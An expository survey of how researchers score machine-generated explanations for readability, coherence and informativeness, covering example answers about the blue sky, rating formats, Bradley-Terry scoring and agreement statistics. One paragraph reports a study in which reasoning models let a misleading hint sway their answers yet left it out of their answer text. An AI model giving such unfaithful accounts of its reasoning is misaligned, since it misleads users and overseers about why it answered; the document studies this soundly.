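# Measuring the readability, coherence and informativeness of machine-generated explanations

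## What the three qualities are and what they leave out

A language model is a program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, how a text should continue. People use language models to answer questions, check claims and support decisions, and the output usually includes reasons as well as answers. An explanation is any text that describes why something is so, why a system gave an answer, or how the system reached it. Comparing explanations requires a way to score them, and much of the scoring concerns three qualities: readability, coherence and informativeness.

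Machine-written explanations come in several forms. A rationale is a short text attached to a system's label. For example, if a fact-checking system labels as "supported" the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States, the rationale might say that the riots took place in Los Angeles County, which has more people than any other. An answer to a "why" question explains the world rather than the system. The model-written texts in *ELI-Why* (2025), a study of how well explanations teach, are answers of this kind. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that researchers introduced chains of thought mainly to get better answers, and that their use as explanations was a by-product.

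Readability is how easily a given reader can take in a text. Coherence is how well the parts of a text connect in topic and order, without contradicting each other. Informativeness is how much relevant information a text gives its reader beyond what the reader already knew or could get from the question. Readability and informativeness both depend on the reader, so the same paragraph can deserve different scores for a child and a physicist.

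### Four answers to one question

Here are four short answers to "Why is the sky blue?", meant for an adult with no training in physics.

- Circular: "The sky is blue because blue is its colour. When you look up on a clear day, blue is what you see. That is why people call it a blue sky."
- Technical: "N₂ and O₂ molecules act as induced dipoles whose scattering cross-section varies as λ⁻⁴, weighting diffuse irradiance towards short wavelengths; declining solar output and photopic sensitivity below about 450 nm shift the perceived hue from violet to blue."
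- Contradictory: "Sunlight is a mix of colours. Air scatters blue light more than red light. Red is the colour that air scatters most. So the sky looks blue."
- Plain: "Sunlight is a mix of colours. As it passes through the air, gas molecules knock some of it off course, and they do this far more to blue light than to red. That scattered blue light reaches your eyes from every part of the sky, so the whole sky looks blue."

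The circular answer is easy to read and stays on topic, but it adds no information beyond the question. Researchers call the same fault in rationales a "vacuous rationale" and have ways of detecting it. The technical answer is coherent and contains more physics than any of the others, including the reason the sky is not violet, but a lay reader will understand almost none of it. Every sentence in the contradictory answer is short and familiar, and one states the key fact, but the next sentence contradicts it.

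The three qualities overlap somewhat. Some of the contradictory answer's information is lost because a reader cannot tell which sentence to keep, and the technical answer informs only those who can read it. Still, the faults need different repairs. Shorter words, for example, would help the technical answer but not the circular one.

### Clear, connected, informative and wrong

A fifth answer is "The sea covers most of the planet, and water is blue. Sunlight bounces off the sea and carries that colour up into the air. The air spreads the blue light around, so the sky looks blue." This answer is easy to read and coherent, and it offers something new, but it is false. Someone who does not know the physics has no reason to rate it below the plain answer on any of the three qualities.

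Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how explanations affect people who cannot check an answer. They gave high-school graduates problems from a hard engineering entrance exam, each with a model's answer, chosen so that half the answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the answer judged 57.3% of answers to be correct, compared with 66.0% among those who also read an explanation arguing for the answer. Most of the increase came from correct answers, which participants accepted 60.9% of the time without an explanation and 75.0% with one. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from about 53% to about 58%, calculated from the study's accuracy figures. Each group had 25 people who each judged four wrong answers, so the difference is about five judgments in a hundred, which is weak evidence that explanations lead people to accept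 errors. The evidence is stronger that explanations gave little protection against errors, since participants who read them still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a stronger persuasive effect. Language models persuaded people about scientific reasoning questions even when arguing for false claims, although a model's track record tempered this once participants had outside feedback.

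Faithfulness is whether an explanation reports what actually produced the model's answer, whereas correctness is whether its claims about the world are true. Suppose a quiz offers four explanations of why the sky is blue, with a note that a professor favours option B. If the model picks B because of the note but gives only the scientific explanation as its reason, every sentence may be true, but the text misreports how the model chose its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a study of 12 reasoning models, reports 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer text, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of these cases.

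Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that readers cannot be asked to judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Readers can judge plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is. An explanation that helps people do better at a task isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the system decided.

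### One name, several meanings

Researchers use these terms less consistently than the definitions above suggest. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 165 papers that reported human evaluations of texts, published between 2000 and 2019 at the specialist conferences on text generation. The papers contained 478 evaluations under 204 names. The team grouped the evaluations by what each had actually assessed and found 71 distinct criteria. "Readability" covered ten different criteria or combinations of criteria, "coherence" eight, "informativeness" four and "fluency" fifteen.

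The names are certainly used inconsistently, but the count of 71 distinct qualities is uncertain. The papers gave no definition for 279 of the 478 evaluations and omitted the question put to the raters for 311, so the team often had to guess what an evaluation measured. In a test before the last revision of their guidelines, even the five annotators who agreed best reached only 0.25 on this task, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

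Papers define fluency in different ways. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) compares three definitions published in 2020. Yu and colleagues had raters "judging the question fluency". Van de Cruys asked whether a text was "grammatical and syntactically well-formed", but a text can meet that standard and still read badly. Pan and colleagues wanted a question that "follows the grammar and accords with the correct logic", which combines grammar and coherence in a single score. A system could therefore improve on one of these measures of fluency and get worse on another.

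Researchers also define readability and coherence in different ways. In *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020) found that Forrest and colleagues defined readability as "ease of reading", Mahapatra and colleagues as fluency, and Zang and Wan as fluency and coherence together. For coherence, Van de Cruys asked whether a poem was "thematically structured", Barros and colleagues whether a sentence had any meaning, and Juraska and colleagues whether a conversation was grammatical and fluent.

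Recent papers on explanations still define readability in different ways. The raters' instructions in *FaithLens* (2025), a system that detects and explains unsupported claims, count a logical sequence of ideas as part of readability. So does the 0–5 readability scale for chains of thought in *Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision* (2025). In *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series* (2026), readability means clear, fluent writing in a professional register, and consistency is scored separately. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) computes a "clarity" score from the lengths of words and sentences. The contradictory answer about the sky would lose marks on the scales that include logic but do very well on the one that counts syllables.

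"Faithfulness" also has more than one meaning. The Korean-speaking raters in *Polishing Every Facet of the GEM* (2025) gave one model's explanations 0.98 for fluency and 0.80 for faithfulness, which there meant agreement with the facts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes another use, in which a faithful text sticks to what the user supplied.

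### A standard list of criteria

QCET, the taxonomy that Belz, Mille and Thomson published in 2025, is meant to give evaluators fixed names to map their own onto. It has 111 criteria, drawn from three surveys of what researchers already measure. To find the criterion behind an experiment, the three researchers set aside the details of its set-up and ask what it counts as a better system. One team timed eight people booking flights by dialogue and another timed 200 people searching the web, but in both cases a better system lets its user finish a task sooner. Every definition in the taxonomy therefore begins with the words "A better system". The following entries are the nearest to the qualities discussed so far.

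| QCET criterion | "A better system produces…" | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | "outputs that are more readable" | The text |
| Coherence | "outputs whose contents/meaning hang(s) together better" | The text |
| Internal Consistency of Outputs | "outputs that are more consistent in their content/meaning" | The text |
| Informativeness | "outputs that are more informative" | The text |
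| Factual Truth | "texts with fewer real-world untruths" | The text and facts about the world |
| Goodness as Explanation of System Behaviour | "explanations that better help the user understand its behaviour" | The text, a user and the system |

Some of these definitions nearly repeat the criterion's name because Belz and colleagues deliberately avoid defining one criterion in words that name another. Such overlap made definitions of fluency confusing. Most of the explanation is therefore in the accompanying notes. The note on readability ties it to reading ease, with common words and short, simple sentences, and separates it from fluency, since a string of very short, repetitive sentences is readable without being fluent. The note on informativeness allows two senses, how densely a text packs information and whether it supplies the right amount for the occasion. The technical answer about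 the sky is the denser one, but whether it supplies the right amount depends on the reader, whom the entry doesn't mention.

QCET separates coherence from internal consistency, whereas the wider sense of coherence, which rules out contradiction, covers both. The quality in the last row of the table is not faithfulness. The taxonomy's example is a study in which people judged whether a system's explanations were worth reading to understand how it behaved, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation could be rated highly.

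### Judging the text or its effect

A quality can be measured intrinsically, by assessing the text itself, or extrinsically, by assessing its effect on something outside it, most often a reader. For readability, Belz, Mille and Howcroft pair two earlier studies. Forrest and colleagues used an intrinsic measure, asking people how easy an explanation was to read, while Gatt and Belz used an extrinsic one, timing how long people took before clicking to the next screen. The two measures can disagree, because a bored reader may click quickly even when the text is hard to read.

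Informativeness can also be measured intrinsically or extrinsically. An evaluator can have people rate the sky explanations on a scale, or can ask them a question that none of the explanations answers, such as why the setting sun looks red. Readers of the plain answer have a fair chance of working out that the light has crossed more air and lost more of its blue, but the circular answer gives its readers nothing to work from, even if they rated it highly. Extrinsic measures cost more, and their results also depend on everything else about the reader and the task, which is one reason intrinsic measures are so common.

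### Checking a measure

Validating a measure means checking it against something it ought to track. One way is to damage a text deliberately and see whether its score changes. If reversing the order of the sentences in the plain answer doesn't change its coherence score, the score isn't measuring order. More often, researchers compare the measure with readers' judgments of the same texts and report a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together, 0 means they show no such tendency, and −1 means one falls as the other rises.

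Take some invented scores for the readability of the four sky explanations.

| Explanation | Readers' average rating (1–5) | Formula's score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Circular | 5 | 90 |
| Technical | 1 | 10 |
| Contradictory | 3 | 85 |
| Plain | 4 | 70 |

Pearson's coefficient uses the values themselves. Each text's distance from the average rating is multiplied by its distance from the average formula score. The sum of the four products (166.25) is then divided by the largest total possible for ratings and scores with this much spread (188.7), which gives 0.88. Kendall's coefficient uses only the order of the texts. The four texts make six pairs, and the readers' ratings and the formula put five of them in the same order. They differ on the contradictory and plain answers, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Spearman's coefficient, which is Pearson's applied to ranks, is 0.80.

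These apparently good results depend heavily on one text, the technical answer, which is obviously hard. Without it, Pearson's coefficient for the other three drops to 0.24. A formula can therefore achieve a high correlation by distinguishing physics papers from children's books and still be of little use for choosing between two decent explanations.

Many researchers don't check automatic measures against people's ratings, or don't state which quality they are measuring. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, looked at 183 mentions of automatic measures in 50 papers. Their two annotators found a stated quality in only 21% to 36% of those mentions. Of 679 papers that used a language model to rate texts, 254 compared its ratings with people's. In comparisons that covered fluency or coherence, the median correlation was around 0.4 or lower.

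A very high correlation between ratings can also signal a problem. Belz, Mille and Howcroft cite studies in which ratings of supposedly different qualities, such as readability and similarity of meaning, correlated at 0.93 to 0.99 even though raters had scored them separately. The better systems may have been better at everything, or the raters may have formed one general impression and used it for both scores. But a measure can track one quality and not another. In Belz and Reiter's earlier study of weather forecasts, automatic measures correlated strongly with rated fluency and not at all with rated accuracy. So a measure that agrees with readability ratings may be tracking readability or just overall polish, and comparing it with ratings of a quality it should not track can help show which.

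## How people are asked to rate explanations

Researchers often check other measures against people's ratings, so the way they collect those ratings matters. They must choose which qualities to ask about, word the questions, recruit raters, choose an answer format, assign texts to raters and combine the answers into scores. Any of these choices can change which explanation scores highest.

### Criteria and questions

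The question raters answer may not match the name of the criterion. For *Clarity & Fluency*, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), an evaluation of health chatbots, used the question "Is the language clear, grammatically correct, and easy to understand?" Raters chose Yes, Somewhat or No, with guidelines and examples for each option, and recorded a voice note explaining their choice. The question has three parts, and the technical answer about the sky would be grammatically correct but hard to understand. A rating of "Somewhat" doesn't show which part was the problem, although the voice note might.

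Guidelines can also mix different qualities in one criterion. Sun reports a study whose rating guide gave helpfully concrete descriptions of a poor, middling and good explanation on each criterion. For coverage, a middling explanation gives a reason for the prediction but not the main one. But under non-redundancy, the guide also required explanations to respect common sense, so a brief explanation that defied common sense would lose marks for redundancy.

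Researchers can help raters keep the criteria apart by setting a separate task for each one. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites evidence that this makes the scores for different criteria less correlated. Separate tasks cost more because raters must read the texts several times. The survey also warns about leading questions, such as asking how much more fluent text A is than text B, which suggests that A is better.

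### Who should rate

The intended readers should rate readability, and someone who knows the subject or has the source material should rate coverage. A physicist can see that the answer about light bouncing off the sea is false and that the technical answer leaves out little, but is a poor judge of whether a lay adult can follow either. Lay readers know what they found clear, but they can't easily tell what an explanation has left out.

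Many studies use crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. They can stand in for the intended readers when those readers are the general public, and they can judge coverage if researchers give them the evidence. They are a weaker substitute for doctors or professional fact-checkers, whose needs they can only guess at. Some also rush, so researchers add attention checks and discard the data of people who fail them.

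*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) contains separate questionnaires for experts and users. Researchers who did not build the system fill in a "goodness" checklist about the explanation itself. Users fill in a satisfaction scale after working with the system. The items are very similar, but an explanation that experts rate as good may still not satisfy users.

### Response formats

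The four explanations of the blue sky can illustrate the main formats.

| Format | What the rater does | Score for each text | What the format loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered scale | Gives each text a number, such as 1 to 5 | Average rating | A constant standard across raters and days |
| Ranking | Puts all four in order | Average rank | Absolute level and the size of the gaps |
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two, for up to six pairs | Share of wins, or a fitted strength | Absolute level; needs many comparisons |
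| Best-worst choice | Picks the best and the worst of the four | Share of "best" minus share of "worst" | Absolute level and the order of the middle two |

Numbered scales are the most common format. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies used Likert scales, a term that strictly means scales of agreement but in practice covers most ratings from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. A scale is the only one of these formats that can show that all four explanations are bad. But one rater may give a 4 where another gives a 3, and even a single rater's standard drifts. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had crowdworkers use a nine-point scale to rate how positive or negative words and short phrases were. For 180 of the terms, they had the same worker rate the term twice, minutes to days apart. The rating changed in 37% of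 cases, by 1.27 points on average, and changes were more common after longer gaps. Explanations are much harder to judge than single words, so their ratings may well drift more.

Some raters also find a scale too coarse. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019) tried a finer one for the readability and coherence of chatbot replies. Raters could give any number from 0 to 999, relative to a reference value of 100.

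Ranking explanations spares raters from having to use a scale consistently over time, but a useless explanation can still rank first if the others are no better. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) compared scales with rankings for the coherence and repetitiveness of summaries, and found that the best format can differ between the two qualities.

Choosing between two texts is easier still, as *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues, because the rater only has to be consistent within the pair. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures rather than text, raters took 25 seconds with pairwise comparisons and 31 seconds with rating scales, and they agreed with each other more when comparing pairs. The drawback is that the number of pairs grows quickly. For a single question, four explanations make six pairs, but sixteen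 make 120. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) gives this as a large part of the reason such studies are rare. *HEART* (2026), which compared people with 16 language models at giving emotional support, needed 42,000 pairwise comparisons.

### From choices to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

A simple count of wins is unfair if some texts face weaker opponents than others. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this. It gives each text a positive number s, its strength, and the probability that text A beats text B is

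s_A / (s_A + s_B).

Suppose 20 readers choose between the plain and circular explanations of the sky, and 15 prefer the plain one. Strengths of 3 for plain and 1 for circular fit this result, since 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. Suppose also that 12 of 20 readers prefer the circular explanation to the technical one. The technical explanation then has a strength of 2/3, because 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 0.6. No one has compared plain with technical, but the model predicts that plain would win 3 / (3 + 2/3) ≈ 82% of the time, or about 16 times in 20.

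Suppose that 20 readers also compare the plain and technical explanations and split evenly, perhaps because some of them know physics and like the detail. No set of three strengths can match all three results, because a single strength per text cannot represent readers who want different things. The usual solution is to choose the strengths that make the observed choices most probable, which here are about 1.72 for the plain explanation, 1.07 for the technical one and 1 for the circular one. These strengths give the plain explanation only a 63% chance of beating the circular one, although 75% of readers preferred it. They also put the technical explanation slightly above the circular one, although readers who compared the two directly preferred the circular one.

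The strengths have no absolute level either. Multiplying all of them by ten leaves every probability unchanged, so a strength of 3 does not mean that an explanation is good.

Bradley-Terry scores fitted to human choices can also disagree with new human judgments. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) examined pairs of texts that these scores and a language model's scores ranked in opposite orders. Four new annotators judged the pairs without knowing which method had favoured which text. Excluding ties, they agreed with the language model in all cases but one.

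### Best-worst choice

Best-worst choice needs fewer judgments. If a rater calls the circular explanation the most readable of the four and the technical one the least, those two answers settle five of the six pairs. Only the order of the plain and contradictory explanations remains unknown. A researcher might care about that comparison most, but other sets of four can settle it. A text's score is the share of its appearances in which raters chose it as best, minus the share in which they chose it as worst. A text that appears in eight sets and is chosen as best five times and as worst once scores 5/8 − 1/8 = 0.5.

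Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst choice with a nine-point scale on 3,207 words and phrases. For each method, they randomly split the annotations into two halves and correlated the resulting rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst choice and 0.95 for the nine-point scale. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", it was 0.79 for best-worst choice and 0.17 for the scale.

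They gave each method the same number of annotations, but one best-worst annotation covers four items and one rating covers a single item. This hardly matters for single words, but with paragraph-long explanations the rater has four times as much to read per annotation, and much of the saving could disappear. Best-worst choice also isn't always more reliable. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) reports split-half reliability of 0.88 for best-worst choice and 0.46 for a rating scale on one collection of news summaries, but 0.90 and 0.93 on another.

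### Assigning texts to raters

A researcher who can pay for 120 judgments can collect three on each of 40 texts or one on each of 120. Steen and Markert found that, for comparing systems on a fixed budget, collecting several judgments per text gives less reliable results and is less likely to detect a real difference than collecting one judgment per text on more texts. Some texts still need more than one rater so that the researcher can check whether raters agree.

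When twelve people rate ten texts each, the 120 ratings are not independent, because someone who dislikes jargon will dislike it in all ten texts. Steen and Markert found that analyses that treat such ratings as independent can report up to eight times as many false differences as they should.

### A ranking study in full

In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) asked people to rank explanations of why a fact-checking model was sure or unsure of its verdict. They compared three explanations for each of 40 claims. One came from an ordinary prompt, and the other two came from versions of the team's method, CLUE. Both versions find the points where the claim and the evidence agree or conflict and list them for the model to write about. The second also steers the model's attention towards those points as it writes. Sun's 2026 thesis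 reprints the study.

Twelve native English speakers took part through Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. Each ranked the explanations for ten claims, and every claim had three raters. For each claim, they saw two pieces of evidence, the model's verdict (false for half the claims), its certainty as a percentage, and the three explanations under neutral labels in random order. They ranked the explanations from 1 (best) to 3 on five criteria and could tie explanations that seemed almost identical. After a practice example, they also answered two attention checks. The whole task took about 20 minutes, so they spent less than two minutes on each claim on average.

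The table gives the core of the wording that raters saw and the average ranks, where lower is better.

| Criterion | Wording | Ordinary prompt | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | "contains information that is helpful for evaluating the claim and the fact check" | 2.03 | 1.89 | 1.87 |
| Coverage | "does not miss any important points that contribute to the fact check" | 1.97 | 1.78 | 1.76 |
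| Non-redundancy | nothing "redundant/repeated/not relevant to the claim and the fact check" | 2.05 | 1.91 | 1.83 |
| Consistency | no information "contradictory to the claim and the fact check" | 1.88 | 1.78 | 1.82 |
| Overall quality | "Rank the explanations by their overall quality" | 1.97 | 1.91 | 1.93 |

Sun and colleagues report that participants ranked a CLUE explanation first 67–78% of the time and the ordinary one first 24–34% of the time. Two of the three explanations came from CLUE, so random ranking would have put one of them first about 67% of the time. The figure for overall quality was 68%, while the evidence for non-redundancy was somewhat stronger, at 76%. Raters also agreed very little on most criteria, so the study is weak evidence that people prefer CLUE's explanations overall.

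The wording of the criteria also causes problems. The paper's summary describes CLUE's explanations as "more informative", but the closest criterion was coverage, and an explanation can cover the evidence by repeating what the rater has just read. The consistency criterion is odder, because a good explanation will often contradict a false claim, and a rater who followed the instruction literally would mark it down for that.

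Most of this design comes from Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*. They had three annotators rank explanations of 40 verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact on coverage, non-redundancy, non-contradiction and overall quality. Sun and colleagues kept the wording almost unchanged, renamed non-contradiction "consistency" and added helpfulness. In the 2020 study, one explanation of each verdict was the journalists' own summary. The other two came from systems that picked sentences from the full article, one of which was also trained to predict the verdict. The average ranks for coverage were 1.48 for the journalists' summary, 1.68 for the system that also predicted verdicts, and 1.89 for the other system.

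Ties make these averages hard to interpret, because an average rank depends partly on how willing a rater is to call a tie. One annotator's average coverage ranks were 1.21, 1.34 and 1.42, which is possible only with many joint first places. Another's were 1.74, 1.84 and 2.16.

Atanasova and colleagues measured informativeness separately, by asking annotators to decide from each explanation whether the claim was true or false. Both annotators were right for 40% of the journalists' summaries, compared with 30% and 24% of the two systems' explanations. For a quarter of the weaker system's explanations, both said there was not enough information to decide.

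The two studies also used different kinds of rater, and neither used professional fact-checkers. According to *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024), the 2020 annotators were colleagues of the researchers and had experience of fact-checking tasks. Loakman and Lin repeated the coverage ranking with three PhD students and got the same order.

### Length, order and agreement with the answer

A longer explanation is more likely to include the point a rater is looking for, so it should score higher on coverage, but it also takes more effort to read. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes an experiment that varied the length and complexity of explanations, in which people were less satisfied as complexity increased. Extra material can therefore raise one rating and lower another, so researchers who compare a system that gives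 brief explanations with one that gives wordy ones need to report the lengths.

Order matters because the first explanation can set the standard for the next, and a tired rater may skim the last. The gesture study offers some controlled evidence that order affects opinions. Participants who used rating scales before pairwise choice preferred pairwise choice, but those who used them in the opposite order had no reliable preference. Sun and colleagues reshuffled their explanations for each claim. This spreads any advantage of position across the systems, but position may still affect individual rankings, and the team did not measure by how much.

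A rater who thinks the verdict is wrong may also dislike a clear explanation of it. Sun and colleagues' practice example was a claim that ancient civilisations built pyramids in Antarctica, and someone who believed this might find every explanation of the "false" verdict unhelpful. The instructions told participants that their own agreement with the claim didn't matter, but that can't guarantee that they set their beliefs aside. Recording raters' beliefs beforehand and comparing the ratings of believers and doubters would be a stronger check.

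### Feeling informed and being informed

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system. On their Explanation Satisfaction Scale, users choose one of five levels of agreement with each of eight statements. These include that the user understands how the system works, that the explanation has enough detail and seems complete, and that it helps the user judge when to trust the system. Researchers still use the scale, for example in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025).

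The evidence behind the scale is thin. At a meeting of researchers in the field, 35 people judged whether each proposed statement was essential, useful or unnecessary, and Hoffman and colleagues dropped one that many found confusing. Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This was an easy test, because the bad explanations were sparse and contained errors and irrelevant details. The 42.75 average is also higher than the 40 points possible with eight statements worth up to five points each, so the volunteers presumably used a longer version or a different scoring system.

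Even a reliable satisfaction score may be a poor measure of what people learned. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, taught 189 Americans to choose the age at which a person should claim a Social Security pension to receive the most money. One group practised without explanations. Another received "placebic" explanations, which sound like reasons but add nothing. For example, they were told only that claiming at 70 paid the most for a person who would live long. The last group received "actionable" explanations. They were told that such a person should claim later because the monthly payments would be higher. The researchers wrote the explanations, although participants saw them as the work of an AI agent.

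Everyone then took a test without help. Those who had read actionable explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group with no explanations. Their advantage over the placebic group was statistically clear, but their advantage over the group with no explanations was clear only in the bonuses that participants earned for accuracy. Yet the two groups that had read explanations were within half a point of each other in their satisfaction with the agent, on a seven-point scale.

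Participants also rated how much the explanations had helped them, and these ratings did not clearly differ between the two kinds. People who made smaller errors on the test tended to give higher ratings, with a correlation of −0.32 between error and rating. Participants had seen their test results before giving these ratings, so some may have credited the explanations for a good score.

Shymanski and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Chromik and colleagues, in which people rated their own understanding of a system lower after taking a test on it than they had before. The timing of a questionnaire can therefore change its result, since people who have not yet had to use an explanation may overestimate how much they understood.

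## Whether raters agree and results repeat

Ratings are useful only if other people would have given similar ones. Researchers can check this by having several people rate the same explanations or by repeating the study with new raters. The two checks can produce different results, because raters who often disagree about individual explanations may still prefer the same system overall.

### Agreement beyond chance

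Suppose two raters each decide whether 100 explanations are coherent. Each of them calls 90 coherent, and 85 explanations are on both lists.

| | B says coherent | B says incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| A says coherent | 85 | 5 |
| A says incoherent | 5 | 5 |

Percent agreement is the share of texts that get the same label from both raters, here (85 + 5) / 100 = 90%. But two people who called 90% of explanations coherent without reading them would also agree most of the time. Both would say "coherent" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and "incoherent" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

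κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Kappa is low here because one label is rare. Of the ten explanations that rater A calls incoherent, rater B agrees on only five, so a researcher looking for bad explanations would learn little from either rater. If each rater had called 50 explanations coherent and they still disagreed on ten, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of texts as well as the raters, so a kappa from a study of mostly good explanations is not comparable with one from a more varied set.

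Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who put every text into one of several unordered categories. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for three or more ratings per text. In their basic forms, both treat the difference between a 4 and a 5 as equal to the difference between a 1 and a 5, so they are a poor choice for rating scales.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings and can give credit for near misses. Its formula is

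α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same text and D_e is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole collection. On a numbered scale, the disagreement between two ratings is usually the square of the gap between them. There are other versions for ranks and for unordered categories.

Suppose one reader rates the circular, technical, contradictory and plain explanations of the blue sky 5, 1, 3 and 4 for readability, and another rates them 4, 1, 4 and 5. They give the same rating only once, as often as expected by chance, so kappa is 0. But their ratings never differ by more than a point, so alpha is high. The mean squared difference between their ratings of the same explanation, D_o, is (1 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75. The mean squared difference between any two of the eight ratings, D_e, is 5.11, which makes alpha 0.85. This high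 value depends mostly on the technical explanation, which both readers rated 1. Without it, alpha drops to 0.12, because the readers' one-point differences are then nearly as large as the typical difference between any two ratings.

### When almost every text passes

Language models now write so fluently that raters have few faults to disagree about. In *Polishing Every Facet of the GEM*, three native speakers rated the explanations that models gave for their answers to Korean grammar questions. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 1.00 for fluency, and 0.94 and 0.96 respectively for coherence.

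If every rater passes every text, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 100%, so kappa is undefined (0 divided by 0). Such agreement doesn't show whether the raters would notice a clumsy sentence. The coherence score of 0.95 has nearly the same problem. If it means that raters passed 95% of the explanations, two raters who each passed 95% at random would still agree on about 90% of them.

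The study reports moderate agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. This figure covers all four criteria together, so agreement on coherence could be higher or lower. The gap between the two models' coherence scores is also tiny and, with 100 explanations per model, would amount to two explanations.

Researchers can make such ratings more informative by choosing harder questions, or by including some deliberately damaged explanations to see whether raters notice. If they also publish the full table of ratings next to kappa, readers can see whether a low value comes from careless raters or from a shortage of bad texts.

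### One rating and the average of several

Agreement statistics mostly describe how far one rating can be trusted. Researchers usually report averages, which are more reliable because some of the individual errors cancel out. If r is the reliability of one rating, roughly the correlation between two raters' scores for the same texts, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

R = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r).

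The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of several ratings from r, the reliability of a single rating. If r = 0.3, the average of three ratings has a reliability of 0.9 / 1.6 = 0.56, and the average of ten has a reliability of 3 / 3.7 = 0.81. The average of a large panel can therefore be reliable even when individual ratings are not, so a researcher should say which of the two a reliability figure describes.

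A system's score is averaged over many explanations as well as over raters, which can make it steadier than the score of a single explanation. Three raters may not settle which of two explanations of one claim is better, but ratings across hundreds of claims can still show a consistent preference for one system.

### Errors and real differences between readers

The Spearman-Brown formula treats all disagreement as error. Some disagreement is error, as when a tired rater misses a contradiction, but some reflects differences between readers. If five physicists rate the technical explanation of the sky 5 for readability and five lay adults rate it 1, the average is 3, which doesn't represent either group. Ratings from a hundred readers in the same proportions would also average 3, and the estimate would be more precise.

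Asking the same people again helps to separate error from real disagreement. When raters change their own ratings, as they often did in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's study, the change is error. If the physicists and the lay readers all repeat their first ratings, the difference between them is stable. The question could still be the cause, since one group may take "readable" to mean "well written" and the other "easy to follow". Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* that agreement scores mix real differences of opinion with the effects of bad task design, such as unclear instructions or labels. Asking raters for their reasons can help to show which of these caused a disagreement.

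Averaging does little harm when raters disagree mostly by mistake, or when the panel resembles the eventual readers and only their overall opinion matters. It is misleading when groups of readers have different needs. It can also hide a small group of readers whom an explanation fails completely. For example, seven ratings of 5 and one of 1 average 4.5, even though the explanation failed one reader in eight. Majority voting is worse because it discards the minority rating. Researchers who expect such differences should report the ratings for each group, or the share of readers who gave a low rating.

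### One study, two repeats

Belz, Thomson and colleagues, in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, observe that researchers who study language systems almost never test whether a human evaluation would give the same result if repeated. The ReproHum project set out to change this by having many laboratories repeat published human evaluations. One of the studies it chose was Atanasova and colleagues' comparison of fact-checking explanations, in which three annotators ranked a summary by journalists and explanations from two systems for each of 40 verdicts.

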